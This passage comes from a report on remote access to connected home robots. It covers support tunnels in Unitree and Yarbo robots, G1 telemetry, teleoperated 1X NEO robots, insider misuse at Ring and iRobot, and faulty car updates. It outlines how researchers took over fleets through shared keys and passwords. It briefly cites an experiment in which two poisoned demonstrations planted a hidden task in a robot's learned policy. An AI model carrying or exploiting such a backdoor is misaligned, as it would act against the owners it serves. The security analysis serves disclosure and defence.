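Outsiders found these flaws, but their findings are also evidence about the makers' own access. Azdoufal used a capability DJI had built, rather than planting a program on thousands of Romos. DJI's system could already deliver live video from any of them to whoever it treated as the owner, and DJI decides who that is. TechSpot similarly concluded from the Romo case that makers "and potentially their employees" can reach far into customers' private lives with the right credentials. DJI says it keeps the data on servers in the US, but TechSpot noted that Azdoufal had reached it from Spain, so a server's location reveals little about who can use it.

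The same reasoning applies to the Shark vacuums. SharkNinja built them to carry out commands written in a particular field, and Tokay0's certificate let him write in it. At Unitree, Laflamme used the company's own ability to decrypt any robot's key. The programming errors he used afterwards are different, because they gave him access that Unitree had presumably never intended anyone to have. They are evidence of careless software more than of the company's own powers.

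The repairs support this reading, because both companies blocked outsiders but kept their own access. Unitree's ownership check stops one customer from obtaining the key to another customer's robot, but Unitree still holds the private key that decrypts every robot's key. SharkNinja fixed its flaw by changing the rules in the cloud, with no new firmware, so its vacuums can presumably still run commands that SharkNinja sends.

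The outside researchers' work shows that DJI could let someone watch a customer's kitchen without asking the customer or altering the robot. None of the researchers tested the company's internal controls, so how easily an ordinary employee could do this is unknown from their work. DJI may allow only a few people to change permissions, and it may record every change.

None of these cases shows that a maker misused its access. DJI said that most of the activity it had detected was researchers' testing and that it had found no evidence of misuse of customers' data. This is the company's own account, but nobody has published evidence against it. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., there is also no public evidence that criminals exploited the Shark flaw. The researchers could see from outside that the servers permitted too much, but not whether anyone at the companies had taken advantage of it.

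Owners can't inspect the server either. While the Shark flaw remained unfixed, Malwarebytes advised owners to press the company for a fix, and to turn off remote control or disconnect the vacuum from Wi-Fi if they could do without its smart features.

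## Remote support access for diagnosis and repair

A maker can normally use a command server to give a robot only the commands its programmers provided for. Support staff trying to find out why a robot has stopped working often want more access than that. A support tunnel lets them log in to the robot's computer remotely, read its files and run any program on it.

### How a support tunnel works

When the robot starts, a program on it called the tunnel client opens a connection to a server that the maker runs or rents. The router allows this connection because, like the robot's connection to its command server, it starts inside the home. To log in, a technician connects to the same server, which relays what she types over the connection the robot has already opened. She must enter a username and a password or key. If she uses the administrator's account, she can look through the cameras, replace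 any program and delete the record of her visit.

FRP, the tunneling program that Yarbo put on its yard robots for remote support, is also available to ordinary users. Sipeed, a hardware company, builds it into the NanoKVM Go, a small device for controlling a computer remotely. The owner of a NanoKVM Go supplies the server and turns the tunnel on and off from a settings page, so the owner controls this access rather than the maker.

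A hidden tunnel is hard to spot because robots normally make outgoing connections. In *What VPN / networking solution do you use for ROS robots?*, an online discussion among robot developers, one participant advises anyone with a growing fleet to use only outgoing connections.

### Why makers want one

Yarbo's $5,000 robot weighs about 200 pounds, runs on tank treads, and pushes or pulls a mower, snowblower or other attachment. Shipping one back to the maker to fix a wrong setting would be slow and expensive. With a remote login, staff can read the error logs and change the setting the same day. They can also correct a dangerous fault without waiting for a technician to visit.

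Some owners depend on this help. In *What information does yarbo have access to?*, a thread on Yarbo's owners' forum, one owner with a stuck drive motor had switched the robot off, not realizing that support needed remote access. Another owner suggested leaving a faulty robot on and connected overnight, because support staff can work on a schedule about 12 hours off US time. When Yarbo (2026) announced on the forum that it had temporarily disabled its tunnels, a customer with a broken robot asked whether repairs would now take longer.

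Diagnosis without remote access often means more work for the owner. After an update, one Yarbo drove into areas its owner had marked as off limits and destroyed two garden lights and many of the plants around a tree. Writing under Yarbo's *Hotfix Update*, the owner told the company not to ask for logs or treat its customers as testers.

These reasons justify giving a maker some remote access, but not a permanent tunnel that owners don't know about. Staff usually need to log in after an owner has complained, when the owner is likely to agree, so a session that the owner starts and that ends with the repair would cover most cases. The exception is a dangerous fault that the maker discovers first, and an over-the-air update can often fix that.

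### The tunnel in Unitree's robot dog

Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found a remote-access tunnel while tinkering with their own Go1s, robot dogs that Unitree sold for less than $4,000. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) identifies the client as CloudSail, a commercial service mainly for industrial equipment that is hard to reach. The client started whenever the robot was turned on. Unitree had not documented it or asked owners whether they wanted it.

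AHA! explains that the tunnel was open to Unitree and to anyone else who had the right API key, a secret code that identifies a customer to an online service. Axios reported more broadly that it allowed "anyone" to watch customers. The researchers had obtained a working key, which let them open a tunnel to any connected dog and watch live video without a further login. Taking over the dog's computer also required a password, but Unitree shipped the dogs with a standard one that many owners had probably never changed. From that computer, an intruder could try to reach other devices on the home network.

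CloudSail's records showed that 1,919 devices had connected at some point, but only two were active when the researchers looked, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*. The larger number is a fair measure of how many dogs Unitree could have accessed over the years, but not of how many an intruder could have accessed in March 2025.

Unitree took more than a year to withdraw the key after the first public warning in December 2023, according to heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover*. The researchers published their full findings on March 21, 2025. By its own account in GMT8 Press, Unitree changed the key on March 24 and shut down the whole tunnel service on March 29. The client stayed on the dogs, however, and AHA! warned that a new key would expose them again, so it advised owners to disable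 the client themselves.

In TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree rejects the word "backdoor" and calls the problem a security vulnerability. It told Axios that its newer robots had a more secure version, and that such tunnels were a "common feature among many robots on the market". If they are common, there is more reason for concern. At least one household robot, an iLife vacuum, also contained a remote login program.

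The researchers could not tell why Unitree had installed the tunnel. They found an unfinished payment page for it, which suggests that the company had planned to sell owners remote access. They also wondered whether Unitree had put the page there as an excuse in case someone found the tunnel client. An abandoned product seems more likely, but that would still have given Unitree the same access as a deliberate backdoor.

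Evidence that anyone misused the tunnel is much weaker. Unitree reported hacking, which would be misuse by outsiders, but the company may have meant the researchers' own tests, which Axios says they ran on each other's robot dogs. The researchers left open whether anyone had abused the tunnel and did not report that Unitree's staff had spied on a customer.

### The tunnel in Yarbo's yard robots

A year later, Makris examined Yarbo's phone app and the files on its robots. He found three weaknesses that were much worse together. The undocumented tunnel made every robot reachable through the internet. It required a username and password, but every robot had the same administrator password. Yarbo's messaging system, like DJI's, also let someone with access to one robot receive messages from the others. An attacker could therefore pick out a particular robot from its messages, reach it through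 the tunnel and log in with the shared password. AHA! concluded that the combination allowed "fleet-wide compromise".

Owners could do little about it. Scheduled tasks could restart the client if someone stopped it, and another program could restore its files if someone deleted them. TechSpot reported that a factory reset did not remove the tunnel and that firmware updates restored missing files and the shared password.

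Yarbo (2026) said its file-restoring program was meant to protect important services from accidental deletion. This is believable, because many computers have programs that repair damaged system files. But Yarbo's program also restored the tunnel when an owner had removed it deliberately, and the company acknowledged that this could damage trust.

In *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, Hollister (2026) describes watching Makris, who was in Germany, take over a robot that was mowing a field in upstate New York. Makris turned it with an on-screen joystick and could see a white house through its camera. He could also get owners' email addresses, Wi-Fi passwords and exact locations. Hollister drove to one of the locations in California, where the owner, Wayne Yu, confirmed that the passwords were correct.

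With another owner's permission, Hollister, a reporter, then lay down in a robot's path while Makris drove it from nearly 6,000 miles away. The blades were off, and Makris drove in reverse so that the treads would reach Hollister first. The robot climbed onto his chest and pinned him down before Makris moved it off. This shows that a remote driver could hurt someone, although a robot driving forward might have detected a person sooner.

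Makris also said that a remote user could release the robot's emergency stop after someone had pressed the red button. Hollister's account of the test doesn't describe anyone trying this, so the claim rests on Makris's word. If he is right, the button relied on software, because a button that physically cut power to the motors would have kept the robot still whatever commands it received. The release was one of the robot's built-in commands, so an attacker wouldn't have needed the tunnel to send it. The tunnel would also have let an attacker reprogram the robot, including its safety functions.

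The published accounts show that Yarbo, and anyone who found the same weaknesses, could get extensive access to the robots. AHA! and Hollister describe no intrusions other than Makris's own. Neither reports that a Yarbo employee watched a family through the tunnel or that a criminal used it.

### Six thousand robots or eleven thousand

Published counts of the affected robots differ by almost a factor of two. An article carried by the radio station WFMD cites Makris's report for a figure of roughly 6,000 "currently affected" robots. Hollister writes that Makris was tracking more than 11,000 worldwide and had mapped about 5,400 of them, in the United States and Europe. TechSpot also gives a total of around 11,000, but places roughly 5,000 in the United States alone.

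The larger figure is the better estimate of how many robots' data Makris could see. The article doesn't define the 6,000, which may cover only robots that were online when he wrote his report, or a smaller region. Neither figure counts robots that he entered. Information Age writes that he could take control of over 11,000, which extrapolates from a few demonstrations to the whole fleet. That is reasonable for robots that had the same password and tunnel and were switched on and connected.

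### What Yarbo promised

Makris first contacted Yarbo on April 12, 2026. He found no security contact, and customer support described the remote access as a safe feature that only Yarbo's engineers would use to diagnose problems. Yarbo also told him that his robot was "completely secure and under your exclusive control". The claim of exclusive control contradicted support's description, because the robot had a tunnel for the company's engineers.

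Makris published on May 7 without waiting for a fix because he thought Yarbo would otherwise not take the problem seriously. Security researchers generally avoid doing this because it also informs criminals. The next day, co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann wrote that the main findings were accurate, apologized, and announced that Yarbo had temporarily disabled the tunnels and reset the administrator passwords. Yarbo's quick response, after almost four weeks of reassurance, supports Makris's judgment about the company, though owners bore the risk in the meantime.

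Under Kohlmann's plan, Yarbo would keep remote access, but only authorized staff would be able to log in, and only after the user had authorized it. The company would "gradually" start recording these sessions. Hollister (2026), in *Here is Yarbo’s promise to fix the robot mower*, pointed out that Yarbo had already falsely claimed that only authorized employees could get in. Yarbo could also later drop the requirement for user authorization on its own if the tunnel stayed on the robot and the company's systems enforced that requirement.

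On May 9, Yarbo's spokespeople defended keeping the tunnel, arguing that safety, connection and service problems would be harder to solve quickly without it. They said the company might let owners opt out. Two days later, Kohlmann promised "no remote backdoor unless the user decides to opt-in" (Hollister, 2026, *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor*). An owner with a problem would normally send in a log file first. If that wasn't enough, the owner could run a setup script already stored on the robot to install a temporary, single-use tunnel.

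This was a much better promise than the first, because owners don't have to rely on the staff's restraint if the robot has no working tunnel. They would still have to trust Yarbo not to put a permanent tunnel back in a later update.

### Whether the pledge was carried out

Yarbo had expected to finish the first phase of its user-authorized system within a week of May 8. About a week later, it announced firmware version 3.13.7. The notes covered night lights, the Lithuanian language and a route-planning fault, and referred readers to the company's security page for the rest. On the forum, one owner complained that Yarbo had not said whether the new system was ready. Another replied that the first phase was done, but offered no evidence.

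The company later published two undated progress notices. In the first, Yarbo (2026) reported that it had destroyed the shared credentials for the old tunnel, disabled the connections on its servers and replaced the old administrator passwords. These measures should keep out anyone using the method Makris found. Yarbo did not report in that notice that it had removed the client from the robots.

The second notice, which Yarbo calls Phase II, deals mainly with the messaging flaw. Robots and users can now exchange messages only with devices they own or have permission to use. Each robot uses its own certificate to obtain short-lived credentials, and the app no longer contains shared credentials. These protections require firmware 3.13.11 and a new version of the app.

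In Phase II, Yarbo also says it has implemented the "key security improvements" it had outlined. Neither notice mentions the opt-in tunnel, the setup script or a way for owners to authorize a visit. Yarbo says it has closed the old tunnel at its end, but the notices don't confirm that it has kept its promise to install a new one only at the owner's request. WFMD advises owners to ask Yarbo what remote access remains and whether they will get "a true off switch".

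### Checking that a tunnel is gone

Yarbo is giving each robot its own administrator password, so that a thief who learns one password cannot get into the whole fleet. But Kohlmann told Hollister that the company will not give these passwords to owners. When all the robots shared a password, an owner with the right skills could log in and look for the tunnel client. Without the new passwords, owners have to rely on what Yarbo tells them about it.

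The Go1, by contrast, had a widely known standard password. An owner could log in and disable the tunnel with a couple of commands, but a stranger who reached the robot could log in just as easily.

Owners can still watch the robot's traffic from outside the robot. AHA! recommends looking for unexpected outgoing connections and keeping the robot on a separate part of the home network. Monitoring may reveal a tunnel that is always open, but it won't reveal a setup script that is waiting to run. Owners may also be unable to tell an encrypted support session from the robot's ordinary messages to the maker's cloud.

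Kohlmann said the company was in touch with Makris, who might be able to check the changes. An independent inspection would be worth much more than another notice from Yarbo, but it would apply only to the version he inspected.

Yarbo could give owners the passwords to their own robots without exposing the rest of the fleet, as long as each robot has a different one. But some owners would lose the password, give it to a scammer or damage the software of a machine with blades, so Yarbo has a reason to be careful. It could instead give owners read-only access to the robot's files, which would be enough for an expert to look for the tunnel.

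## Telemetry and remote human operators

Telemetry reaches the maker without anyone logging in to the robot, as staff must do when they use a support tunnel. Some makers also employ people to drive robots remotely in customers' homes, which is called teleoperation. The operator steers using the robot's cameras, so teleoperation always sends video out of the home.

### What a robot reports and why

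A household robot can send its maker almost anything its sensors measure. Makers use the data to run the service, diagnose faults and train learned policies.

| Data | Running the service | Diagnosing faults | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor maps | Show the home in the app | Find where the robot gets stuck | Teach navigation in varied homes |
| Video and photographs | Let an owner or operator see the room | Show what the robot hit | Teach the robot to recognize and handle objects |
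| Sound | Interpret spoken commands | Reveal a grinding motor | Improve speech recognition |
| Location | Find a lost or stolen mower | Link failures to weak signal or terrain | Little use indoors |
| Joint states (positions, loads and temperatures of the motors) | Check that the robot can start a job | Detect a worn or overheating motor | Record movements for a policy to copy |
| Fault codes and logs | Tell the owner that a wheel is jammed | Reconstruct what went wrong | Pick out failures to learn from |

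A single recording can serve every purpose in the table. Video that lets an owner check on a pet can also train a robot's control policy. EU law gives users a right to much of their devices' data, but nobody can tell from the network traffic what the maker will do with it. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, which covers an industrial robot dog, divides the data into service logs and performance metrics. The company says it collects both to fix problems and improve performance.

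### How telemetry adds to a maker's control

Telemetry makes the maker's other powers much more useful, although it can't move a robot itself. A maker that knows each robot's software version, battery level and current task can choose which robots to update or command. It can then check whether the change worked instead of waiting for customers to complain.

The data also affects what robots do later. In imitation learning, a person drives a robot through a task, such as opening a door, while the robot records its camera images and the person's movements. Training then adjusts a neural network until it produces similar movements from similar images. The maker sends the trained network to its robots in an update, and they record more data for the next round of training.

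According to *1X*, a company profile by Segal (2025) for the research firm Contrary, 1X trained the control network of its humanoid robot, NEO, on recordings of both NEO and an older wheeled robot, including failed attempts. 1X also used thousands of hours of video and movement data from homes and offices to train a "world model", a network that predicts what will happen if the robot moves in a certain way. Its engineers can use these predictions to test new policies before installing them on a robot.

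Whoever chooses the recordings therefore influences every robot that receives the resulting policy. In the backdoor experiments described earlier, two poisoned demonstrations among about 200 were enough to plant a hidden task.

### What researchers captured from a Unitree G1

The most detailed public evidence about a humanoid's telemetry comes from two 2025 studies of Unitree's G1 by the security company Alias Robotics. Few G1s are in ordinary homes. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026) cites a report that individual developers and academic or research organizations bought 74% of the humanoids Unitree sold in 2025.

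The G1 encrypts its reports, so someone watching the network would see where they went but not what they contained. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) worked from inside his own robot and recorded the data that its programs passed to their encryption function before it was encrypted, so he did not have to break the encryption on the traffic. He did break one layer of the separate encryption on the robot's configuration files.

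The robot's messages, recorded for ten minutes on September 9, 2025, were about 4,500 characters long. They gave the voltage of each battery cell, the robot's tilt and heading, the position and temperature of its motors, the programs it was running, and its memory and processor use. The robot was set to send such a report every 300 seconds. It connected to Unitree's servers within five seconds of starting up and reconnected automatically after an interruption.

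The data rates in Mayoral-Vilches's study do not match its totals. The study gives rates of about 1.03 megabits per second to one server and 0.39 to another, but the totals for the ten minutes were only 187,378 and 27,301 bytes. Those totals give average rates of about 2,500 and 360 bits per second, roughly 400 and 1,000 times lower than the stated rates. The higher figures may be the connection's speed during short bursts.

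The lower figures rule out a continuous stream of video or ordinary phone-quality speech on these two connections. At most three reports, or about 14,000 bytes, fit into ten minutes at 300-second intervals, so something else accounts for most of the traffic to the first server. The remaining traffic could be routine messages that keep the connection open or manage updates. It is also enough data for a photograph or a short sound clip, although Mayoral-Vilches lists neither among the contents he read.

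Where the reports went is also disputed. The robot's settings named one server for China and a default server for everywhere else. Mayoral-Vilches places the two servers that received the reports in China. In a shorter paper on the same robot, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre also describe them as Chinese infrastructure, but don't explain how they located them. The separate setting for the rest of the world is consistent with servers outside China, but doesn't prove that Unitree put any there.

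### Whether the G1 sends sound and video

According to the longer study's abstract, the G1 sends audio, visual and other data to external servers. The evidence that it sends audio and visual data is indirect. Mayoral-Vilches found more than 40 internal channels in use between the robot's programs, carrying sound from the microphones, video from the head camera, laser scans of the surroundings and satellite positioning data. He also found software that can stream video through Amazon's cloud, and a separate connection for the robot's conversation program. The robot had no light or sound to alert people nearby that it was recording.

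All of this shows that the G1 can collect sound and video and has the means to send them, but not that it sent them to Unitree. The shorter paper is more careful on this point. It reports that its "limited telemetry inspection" could not confirm such transmission, and argues only that the channels could be used for surveillance.

In *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, a review from the Czech research institute CIIRC, Tomáš Jochman reaches a similar position. He describes the internal channels as suitable for transmission and notes that the direct public evidence rests mainly on these two studies, which nobody has replicated at scale across firmware versions. He also warns against dismissing the data that the robot did send. Over months, motor positions and movement readings could reveal when people use the robot and how the rooms are laid out.

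Some later accounts dropped these qualifications, but IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) stayed within the evidence, saying that the transmitted data "could potentially include" audio and video. By September 2026, Humanoid Guide was describing the research as an allegation that the robot regularly transmitted both. It added that no independent audit of the whole robot had settled the disagreement.

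Researchers could run a better test fairly simply by repeating the capture for several days on a robot in normal use, including every connection, and comparing the traffic while people talk in front of the robot with the traffic in an empty room.

Owners have few good ways to stop telemetry themselves. Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1 restarted its telemetry programs if someone stopped them, and that encryption kept users from editing the list of servers. CIIRC recommends isolating the robot on its own network and allowing only approved connections, which is realistic for a university but not for most families. Blocking telemetry can also backfire, as it did for one owner whose vacuum then stopped working.

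### Unitree's reply

Unitree responded on September 29, 2025, in a statement reported in Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). The company said its robots are offline by default and connect to the internet only if the customer sets this up and authorizes it. A connected robot may send "basic product information", such as its serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore or in the customer's own country. Unitree said it collects no private or sensitive data without the user's authorization, and that it had completed most of the fixes for the flaws researchers had reported.

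This fits the captured messages fairly well, since battery voltages and motor temperatures are health data. It contradicts the researchers about where the servers are. Unitree could settle the disagreement by publishing the location of each regional server and letting an outsider check the locations.

The reply is weaker on consent. An owner who connects a robot to Wi-Fi to get updates has not obviously agreed to a report every five minutes, and Mayoral-Vilches found no way to refuse the reports while keeping the connection. He believes this breaks European and Californian privacy law, but that is his own legal opinion. Unitree's privacy policy for its Unitree Go app does disclose that the company collects some data, including the name and password of the owner's Wi-Fi network, which many people would consider more sensitive than the robot's joint temperatures.

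### Contractors and employees who saw inside homes

In December 2022, Eileen Guo of MIT Technology Review reported that she had obtained 15 images recorded by Roomba vacuums in 2020, including one of a woman sitting on a toilet. iRobot had sent the images to Scale AI, a company that pays people to label pictures used to train neural networks, and workers in Venezuela had posted them in private online groups.

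iRobot said the images came from modified test robots that it never sold, and that the testers had signed agreements to share video. That makes the case poor evidence about what ordinary Roombas were sending. It is better evidence about training data, because the images left the company through the normal labeling process, and no one had to break in to get them. Some testers later told the magazine that they felt misled. Their agreement with iRobot had done nothing to stop a stranger on another continent from sharing the pictures.

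The other case involved fixed cameras. In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, filed a complaint against Ring, Amazon's doorbell and security camera company. The FTC alleged that Ring had given all its employees, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, full access to every customer's videos. Over about three months in 2017, one employee viewed thousands of recordings of at least 81 women, many from cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms. He stopped only after a colleague noticed. Ring could not determine how many other employees had done the same, because it had not monitored who watched which videos.

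Ring denied breaking the law but settled for $5.8 million, so no court tested the allegations. If they are accurate, an insider misused a login that worked as Ring intended. The women could not have noticed this from their homes. A robot adds to the problem because its camera can move from room to room, whereas a customer can decide where to mount a doorbell.

### How an operator takes over NEO

1X makes remote viewing part of its NEO robot, which is 5 feet 6 inches tall, weighs 66 pounds, and costs $20,000 or $499 a month. On its order page in October 2025, 1X promised "basic autonomy" on arrival. For complex tasks the robot hasn't learned, an owner can schedule an "Expert" from 1X to supervise it remotely. The session gets the task done and gives the robot an example to learn from.

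The operator wears a virtual reality headset and sees through NEO's two cameras. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that the operator can hear through the robot's microphones. NEO relied heavily on operators when 1X opened orders. In a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter, it did nothing autonomously (Fortune, 2025).

1X has described several limits on these sessions, mostly in interviews with its chief executive, Bernt Børnich. According to Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025), an operator can't take control without the owner's approval, and lighted rings at the robot's ears change color while an operator is active. Owners can mark no-go zones where the operator can't send the robot. 1X can also blur people so the operator doesn't see them.

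The accounts differ on details that would matter to a family. Ynetnews' *NEO* describes approval as time windows that the owner sets in an app. An owner who opens a window from nine to five agrees to much more than one who confirms each session. Ynetnews also describes blurring the faces of people who don't wish to appear, which would leave the body of someone in a towel visible, while Unpublished describes blurring the whole person. The description of no-go zones covers a robot under remote control, so it is unclear whether NEO could enter the same bedroom by itself with its cameras on.

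Owners can also control NEO from anywhere in the world with the app and a headset. An owner could use this to let in a plumber, but a thief who stole the owner's login might be able to use the robot's hands inside the house. Owners can also watch the other residents, who may not have agreed to this. According to The Jerusalem Post, Børnich acknowledged that there is always a risk of security breaches.

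### Which computer enforces the limits

1X could enforce each of these limits on the robot or on its own servers, and the choice determines how much an owner has to trust the company.

If the robot itself checks for approval, it can refuse any operator who lacks a valid authorization from the owner's phone. If a server does the checking instead, anyone who can change the schedule or get around the check can start a session. DJI's servers had that kind of flaw when they accepted one customer's token for thousands of other people's vacuums.

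If the robot blurred people before sending video, clear images of them would never leave the house. A server could also hide people from the operator, but 1X would still receive the clear video and could store it or use it for training. NEO's onboard computer is powerful enough that local blurring should be feasible, though it might delay the picture slightly and would sometimes miss people.

The robot could enforce a no-go zone by stopping at the line whatever command it receives, or the operator's software could enforce it by not sending commands to cross. Neither method would stop the cameras from looking into a bedroom through an open door.

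1X has not published which computer enforces any of these limits. The order page doesn't mention approval, no-go zones or blurring. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers matters such as website visits, payments and marketing, but not the robot's cameras, microphones or operators. Yet 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) require buyers to confirm that they have read this policy and consent to it. The same terms treat product information on the website as a "general illustration" that carries no warranty. The terms of sale may contain firmer commitments, but buyers see them only when they are invited to complete the purchase. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, complains that makers of connected robots generally promise consent systems and restricted zones but often leave the technical details unclear.

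Enforcement on the robot would be better, but a maker that can update NEO's software could remove a no-go zone or keep the ear rings from changing color. Monitoring the home network might not reveal video being sent, because NEO has 5G as well as Wi-Fi and could bypass the owner's router.

### How many homes have a NEO

No public count of NEOs in homes appears to exist as of December 2026. In July, Mielnik (2026) expected the robot to reach American homes at the end of the year, with operators controlling it at first (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). OODA Loop also gave December as 1X's delivery target and noted that the company had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous at launch.

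In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported that NEO was already on sale but that an operator in a headset controlled it. The Russian headline says humanoids have finally come to apartments, but it gives no number, and a robot on sale is not necessarily in anyone's home.

1X has not published how many families its operators can see or how many sessions each operator handles, so nobody outside the company can tell. Its production targets can't replace a count of those families. Segal lists plans for thousands of robots in 2025 and tens of thousands in 2026, but the order page offered US deliveries only from 2026, though some early testers had NEOs before then.

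### The argument over household data

Børnich defends the arrangement as a "social contract" that buyers accept. "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," he told the Wall Street Journal. Segal explains the reasoning. Language models became capable by learning from the variety of text on the internet, and no comparable collection exists for physical chores. A factory robot handles the same parts every day, but every home has different cupboards, pets and piles of laundry. A robot that has practiced only in a laboratory will probably fail in a stranger's kitchen.

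This is a good argument that 1X needs data from many homes, but a weaker one that it needs data from every customer, and 1X seems to accept this in its own policy. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes the company's published answers to common questions, in which 1X says owners "can always opt out" of helping to improve NEO. The company also says that it doesn't sell the data or use it to build profiles of customers. BGR describes the opt-out as covering "certain" collection, so 1X may still collect some data from owners who opt out. An operator would still need live video to do the laundry for an owner who had opted out of training.

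1X could also pay volunteers to record their homes, but that would be slower and more expensive. The iRobot leak shows that the volunteers' privacy would still be at risk, although fewer people would be exposed and they would know that they were taking part in a test.

Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer who used to head the internet and technology bureau at the New York Attorney General's office, told TechRadar that the data could range from where a family keeps its dish soap to live video of the children. She wants companies to anonymize it, keep it only as long as necessary and tell people how to delete it. She said that data people assume is private can be obtained through a subpoena, a search warrant or a break-in.

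In a TechRadar poll of its WhatsApp followers, 409 of the 870 respondents were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, 340 called it a total breach of privacy, 73 had always dreamed of such a robot, and 48 were happy for it to train in their home. The respondents aren't a representative sample, but the result suggests that many buyers would opt out if 1X made the option easy to find.

McGee's most difficult objection is that once a company has trained a model on someone's data, the training is "virtually impossible to completely unwind". A maker can delete a video of a kitchen, but it has no practical way to find that video's effect among millions of weights. The Ring settlement dealt with this by requiring the company to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. For 1X, a similar order could mean retraining the network that controls every NEO.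 An owner who opts out before the first session avoids the problem, but if she opts out a year later, the network used by her robot and everyone else's may already have been trained on data from her home.

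## What remote updates have done in cars and other connected products

Few people have measured how updates affect household robots, and robots that can lift and carry are only now going on sale. Cars have a much longer record of remote updates. Tesla has been sending software to customers' cars since the early 2010s, and most other carmakers have followed. A modern car has a telematics module, a small computer with its own mobile connection, which reports to the maker and receives software for the car's other computers. A connected robot has much the same arrangement, though the machines differ in weight and speed.

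### Shorter stopping distances and smaller batteries

In May 2018 Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests products, found that a Tesla Model 3 took 152 feet to stop from 60 miles per hour. That was 7 feet more than a full-sized Ford pickup truck needed, according to Fortune (2018). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said software could fix this, and Tesla began sending out an update on May 25. When Consumer Reports tested the car again, it stopped in 133 feet.

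The improvement was 19 feet. If both cars braked evenly, the one with the old software would still be going about 21 miles per hour where the updated one had stopped. Jake Fisher, who ran the car tests and had driven more than 1,000 models in 19 years, was surprised that an update could do this.

This is close to the best case for remote updates. Tesla corrected a dangerous weakness within days, in cars whose owners would probably never have noticed it or gone to a garage about it. But software that can shorten a car's stopping distance by an eighth could also lengthen it, and few owners would be able to measure the change. The public knows about both the fault and the improvement because an outside organization measured them.

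A year later, a Tesla update reduced how far some cars could go on a charge by lowering their batteries' maximum voltage. Tesla said it was changing how its cars charged "out of an abundance of caution" after a Model S caught fire in Hong Kong in May 2019, NBC DFW reported. The US lawsuit that followed covered 1,743 Model S sedans. Their maximum voltage was 10% lower for about three months and 7% lower for another seven, until Tesla released a corrective update in March 2020.

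Owners sued in August 2019, and in 2021 Tesla agreed to pay $1.5 million. Each owner would get $625, with the rest going to fees and legal costs, according to Green Car Reports. That article describes the batteries as back to full capacity in March 2020, but the settlement documents, as relayed on the owners' forum Tesla Motors Club, list 1,552 cars as fully restored and 57 batteries as replaced. Tesla expected the other 134 cars to recover over time.

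Tesla's stated reason, reducing the risk of battery fires, was respectable. A fire in a garage at night is much worse than a shorter range, and many owners might have accepted the loss if Tesla had explained it and asked them. Owners could not restore the missing charge themselves, so they had to wait ten months for Tesla to do it and about two years for the settlement money. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether Tesla had been entitled to reduce the batteries' charge.

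### Updates that went wrong

Rivian, which makes electric trucks, released version 2023.42 of its software on November 13, 2023. Owners who installed it straight away got progress bars that never finished and blank screens. In a statement quoted by InsideEVs, a Rivian employee said someone had made a "fat finger" error and sent out "the wrong build with the wrong security certificates".

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-783* (2023), which Rivian filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes a faulty software update. The trucks still drove, but the driver could lose the controls for the windshield defroster, which made this a safety defect. Rivian noticed the problem and cancelled the update within two hours, but 1,463 vehicles had already installed it. Rivian released a corrected version on November 15 and had repaired all of them by November 19. It knew of no crashes or injuries.

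Rivian first told owners that some trucks would need a physical repair, but this turned out to be unnecessary, and 404 Media corrected its headline. The trucks could still receive software with blank screens, so a second update could undo the first. Owners also had to start the installation themselves, so those who were busy or were waiting for others to try it first avoided the problem.

A more dangerous failure occurred at Jeep, where some owners of Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids installed an over-the-air update on October 10, 2025, and then reported error messages and sudden losses of power while driving, according to the Cars.com article *24,000-Plus Jeep Wrangler 4xe PHEVs Recalled for Software Update Issue*. Jeep's US manufacturer, FCA US, traced the fault to the telematics module, which, with the new software, might not communicate fully with the processor that controls the hybrid drive.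 The processor might then restart, and if this happened on the road, the car lost drive power without warning.

FCA US recalled 24,238 cars and estimated that all of them had the defect, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025). It is less clear how many actually lost power. By October 14, NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints and Canada's transport department had received seven. FCA US also had records of 111 customer requests for help, 69 field reports and 55 other service records. Some of these probably describe the same cars. The fault could stop a car on a highway, but the company knew of no accidents or injuries.

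As a temporary measure, FCA US prevented further power losses through "an update to the backend policy". The filing doesn't explain this phrase, but it most likely means a change on the company's own servers. If so, a setting that owners couldn't see helped determine whether a Jeep kept its power. The final repair took longer. FCA US had planned to notify owners from late November, and in its draft letter, *Important Safety Recall*, it offered to tell them when the parts became available.

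The telematics module in FCA US's cars handled communications, and nobody at the company had intended it as a way to stop cars remotely. Most drivers would have assumed that a fault in it could, at worst, disable the traffic reports.

In August 2017, LockState, a small American company, mistakenly sent some of its smart door locks software meant for a different model. About 500 locks stopped responding to their keypads, many of them on homes rented out through Airbnb, where guests relied on a door code. The software also prevented the locks from reconnecting to LockState's servers, so the company could not fix them remotely. Customers had to mail back part of the lock or wait for a replacement, and use an ordinary key in the meantime.

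Automatic rollback would rescue a robot from LockState's mistake only if the maker had programmed it to treat a lost connection as a failure.

### Whether Yutong could stop a bus in Oslo

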